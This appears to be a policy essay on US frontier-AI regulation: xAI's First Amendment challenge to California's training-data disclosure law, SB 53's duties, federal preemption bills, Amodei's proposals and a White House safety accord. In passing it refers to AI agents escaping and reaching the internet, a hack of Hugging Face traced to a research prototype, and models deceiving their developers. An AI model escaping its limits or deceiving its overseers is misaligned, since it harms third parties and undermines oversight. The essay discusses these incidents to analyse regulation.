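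Scientific disputes can also make a disclosure controversial. The Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about radiation from cell phones, but it has rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold see an unstated pattern in these cases, with judges more comfortable requiring a company to explain how its product works than to suggest that the product is harmful.

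### xAI's suit over training data

Under California's AB 2013, anyone who offers generative AI to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

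xAI argued that its choice of data is a trade secret, and that forcing it to disclose that choice violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". The company also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague to follow. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for xAI while the case continued.

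On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data transparency law. He accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Anthropic and OpenAI's compliance with the law also weakens xAI's argument, according to *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit* in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sided with California in the case.

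The speech claim came closer to succeeding. xAI said California wanted to expose biased data and so influence the opinions its models express, which would have required strict scrutiny. Bernal found no such aim in the law. The long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that the passage about bias xAI cited came from a labor federation that supported the bill. Bernal reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they would help people choose between products. A customer might want to know, for example, whether a model had learned from medical data before asking it medical questions.

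But Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* except against misleading advertising. He thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning under *Central Hudson* but had not yet shown that it was likely to. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, because the law lists what to include in a "high-level summary."

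xAI's trade-secret and speech claims create a problem for both sides. The more general a summary is, the less a competitor can learn from it, which helps California against the trade-secret claim. But a very general summary may not tell consumers much either, and under *Central Hudson* the state has to show that the law directly advances its purpose. Shen and colleagues' criticism that companies can satisfy AB 2013 with vague phrases could therefore become evidence for xAI. A more demanding law would be more useful to consumers, but it would also give xAI a better argument that it was losing a secret.

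xAI appealed and wants the Ninth Circuit to apply strict scrutiny. In its May brief, it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California wants a more lenient test than Bernal used, as do its supporters, including 28 scholars and civil society groups who joined a brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026). At a hearing on November 18, the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's challenge and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Dorothy Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

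The court's reasoning could matter more than which side wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling applying strict scrutiny would endanger nearly any disclosure law, including SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do much less damage to other laws. Even if California wins under *Central Hudson*, other developers would have a stronger basis for suing than they would under *Zauderer*, and each request for an injunction could suspend a law for months.

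### SB 53's duties under the same tests

SB 53 is harder to defend than AB 2013 in one respect, because it concerns danger as well as the contents of a product. But its duties differ a good deal from one another, so a court could strike down one and keep the others.

| Duty under SB 53 | Fact or opinion? | Likely position in court |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Fact | Strong |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Fact | Strong |
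| Critical safety incident reports | Mostly fact | Fairly strong |
| Frontier AI framework | The company's own policy, on subjects the state lists | Fairly strong |
| Reasons for changing the framework | The company's own explanation | Fairly strong |
| Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Largely opinion | Weakest |
| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Largely opinion | Uncertain |
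| Ban on misleading statements | Compels no statement | Strong for claims made to customers |
| Duty to follow the framework | Conduct | Strong |

A model's release date and supported languages are as factual as the information on a food label. Incident reports are mostly factual too, since a developer can say when an agent escaped and what it did. Incidents involving deception are the exception, because the developer has to report them only if they show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and deciding whether they do takes judgment.

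The framework resembles the existing policies that the court in *X Corp.* thought a state could require companies to publish. A developer could object that SB 53 makes it write a policy it might not otherwise have, and cover ten subjects the state chose. California's best answer is that the law lets the developer decide what the policy says.

Risk assessments are the most exposed to a free-speech challenge. A developer that has to summarize how likely its model is to contribute to mass deaths is giving an opinion about harm, much like the businesses that had to report on risks to children. It could also argue that the subject is controversial, citing President Donald Trump, who in September 2026 called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But the same article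 reports that Musk agreed that month with a call for slower AI development, which would make it awkward for his company to argue that California was forcing it to express a view it doesn't share.

California could also distinguish the law on children, which raised a fear of censorship because it made businesses judge whether other people's words and pictures were harmful. SB 53 requires a developer to assess its own product. The state would have more trouble showing that this assessment is commercial speech. Bernal relied on the help that training-data summaries give to customers, but the likely victims of an AI-assisted biological attack are not customers choosing an AI product. Investors and business customers do care about such risks, but the state would be defending a public-safety law on the ground that it informs customers.

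Sending the assessment to officials in confidence might not solve the problem, because the Ninth Circuit blocked the reports on risks to children even though they were also confidential. A 2025 climate decision may be more helpful. In its *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the US District Court for the Central District of California declined to block state laws that require large companies to report their emissions and climate-related financial risks. If a state can require companies to forecast climate risks, it has a better argument for requiring them to forecast AI risks.

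To be safer from a free-speech challenge, lawmakers could replace the summaries of risk with the underlying facts, such as which tests a developer ran, what the scores were and how many incidents it found. This is also the kind of countable disclosure that seems to have changed conduct in other industries. But outside reviewers like METR would have less to disagree with if companies never had to state their overall conclusions.

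### Federal preemption and the patchwork argument

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. Supporters of preemption argue that a company operating nationally should not have to follow fifty different sets of AI rules. The Colorado Politics opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (2026) warns of a "tangled thicket" of conflicting state regulation and recommends a federal framework with stricter safeguards where the risk is higher.

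Trump tried to start overriding state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose information. xAI made the same constitutional argument in its suit less than three weeks later. After the Commerce Department's review, the Federal Communications Commission was to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

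A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and the FCC, which regulates communications networks, would need authority from Congress to override one. No FCC standard overriding state law appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. SB 53 and AB 2013 remain in force, and the serious attempts to preempt state laws have moved to Congress.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving general laws and rules on the use of AI in place. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office named AB 2013 as one law the draft would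 affect and said the draft would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while labor and consumer groups objected to blocking state laws.

The patchwork argument is fairly weak for frontier disclosure because the three state laws are already very similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in the United States and abroad that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer can write one document for all three states. Where the laws differ, as in their deadlines for incident reports, it can usually follow the strictest one everywhere. The argument would be stronger if states began to require different tests or safeguards.

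A federal law could also require more than the states do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, under the draft's definitions, an event could be a critical safety incident even if it harmed no one, and a risk could be catastrophic even if the damage came from more than one incident. The draft left out deception of the developer, which is the only kind of near miss that SB 53 covers. Still, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall.

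In July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. That version would still have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Trahan's December revision would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the two rival bills published the same week. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, so preemption could return in exchange for Republican votes.

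### Amodei's case for going beyond disclosure

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 as a way to require transparency without prescribing technical rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the main risks. He says this happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that matter very little can end up taking 95% of the effort. A legislature would struggle to revise a statute as often as a company can revise its own policy.

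Disclosure was supposed to give lawmakers the evidence they lacked to write better-targeted rules. By June, Amodei thought it was time to write them. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved able to find serious software flaws, and he expected biological risks to follow. He proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which a government agency or licensed private testers would examine each of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block any model that failed.

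His essay of November 30, the one announcing Anthropic's training delay, went further. Its proposals, as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them, would require:

- risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, as well as before release;
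- testing by the government or licensed third parties;
- independent evaluators with access like an employee's;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to help build its successors;
- capability thresholds, beyond which the government could stop a company from training or using a model if its safeguards had not kept up.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and a company that followed the rules could still be liable for harm. Amodei welcomed voluntary commitments but argued that even one company that abandons them can put the public at risk.

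Anthropic's conduct shows the difficulty he has in mind. It plans to wait only 14 days before using a new frontier model in its research, a fraction of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Competition probably explains much of the difference, since a company that waits three months may fall behind one that doesn't wait. A rule that bound every developer would remove that pressure, at least within the United States, while publishing the length of the wait would not.

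Other critics consider Amodei's proposals too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts doubt Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei replies that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

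### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

Three proposals before Congress would combine disclosure with power over what companies do. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
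|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main addition to disclosure | Outside verification, and power to block a dangerous model | Approval before release | Binding safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
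| Limits on the pace of development | None highlighted | None highlighted | The regulator could require them |

FRONTIER is closest to a disclosure mandate because it sets no binding safety standards. The July version would have required developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and let outside organizations review them. The government would mostly act on what those reviews found. Under MONITOR, a developer that disclosed everything could still have to wait for permission to release a model.

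The Hugging Face hack illustrates the difference. The main model involved was a research prototype, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. SAFE would have government staff test models before companies use them internally, and those staff might have noticed agents reaching the internet in May. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving a company like Hugging Face a direct claim for its losses, which none of the disclosure laws provides.

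SAFE would also let the regulator limit how quickly a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Maloy. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but SAFE's greatest weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

### The White House accord

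The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. An executive order in June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee these measures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the accord morally binding. However,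 it creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method.

On December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will also "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by that date.

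The accord is almost the reverse of a disclosure mandate, because it concerns what companies do and promises the public very little information. The auditor and the internal team report to the board, so outsiders might never find out if a company hired a lenient auditor or its board ignored a warning. SB 53 could partly fix this, since a developer that wrote the accord's promises into its framework would have to keep them or publish a change. The FTC might also treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it misled customers.

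The accord could still improve safety faster than a statute would. Its first deadlines fall about three months after the signing, whereas the annual audits in Illinois begin in 2028. But Amodei's objection applies fully to the accord, because a company that leaves faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

### A step towards conduct rules, or a substitute for them

The best argument for staying with disclosure is that nobody yet knows which conduct to require. Amodei himself made this argument about 2024, and Cotra's doubts about whether AI safety is ready for audits suggest it still applies. If regulators had to approve models using today's tests, their approval might mean little. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work".

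This argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Regulators would need a reliable test to set a threshold for loss of control, but not to require a developer to keep its test agents off the internet or to wait 60 days before using a new model in its own research.

Conduct rules can also protect the largest companies. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observes that mandatory pre-release reviews would favor well-funded developers and might keep cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. If testing and approval cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $81 billion and more than 3% for one earning $600 million. A delay of several months could hurt the smaller company even more if it had only one product. Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers, as SB 53 largely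 does, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

Trump has drawn the opposite conclusion about the large developers' interests, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. But the developers may not expect the regulation to bankrupt them. That possibility is a reason for lawmakers to examine the details of any rule the largest companies recommend, though it does not make Amodei's proposals wrong.

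An approval system also gives officials more power that they could abuse. Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, warned that officials could use even June's voluntary arrangement against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is one such conflict. Amodei would let officials block models only for his four dangers and would add safeguards against political favoritism. A disclosure mandate carries less of this risk, because an official who dislikes a company can demand documents but cannot keep its product off the market.

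History offers some evidence on whether disclosure leads to conduct rules or replaces them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Lawmakers have since moved back towards regulating conduct. Illinois has added audits to disclosure, and the three federal bills would add the power to block a model. Regulation of toxic emissions followed a similar path, if Bui is right that states used the published figures to write stricter rules.

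But mandatory disclosure contributed little to the change in Washington. Members of Congress were reacting mainly to Mythos, which Anthropic itself announced, and to the Hugging Face hack, which the victim made public. To supply the evidence Amodei hoped for, disclosure laws would have to cover near misses and let officials publish what they learn.

Waiting for that evidence has drawbacks when models improve this quickly, but so does giving up disclosure before its replacement is ready. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would start in July 2028. Until then, the public would still depend on the state disclosure laws for much of what it could learn about the developers' precautions.
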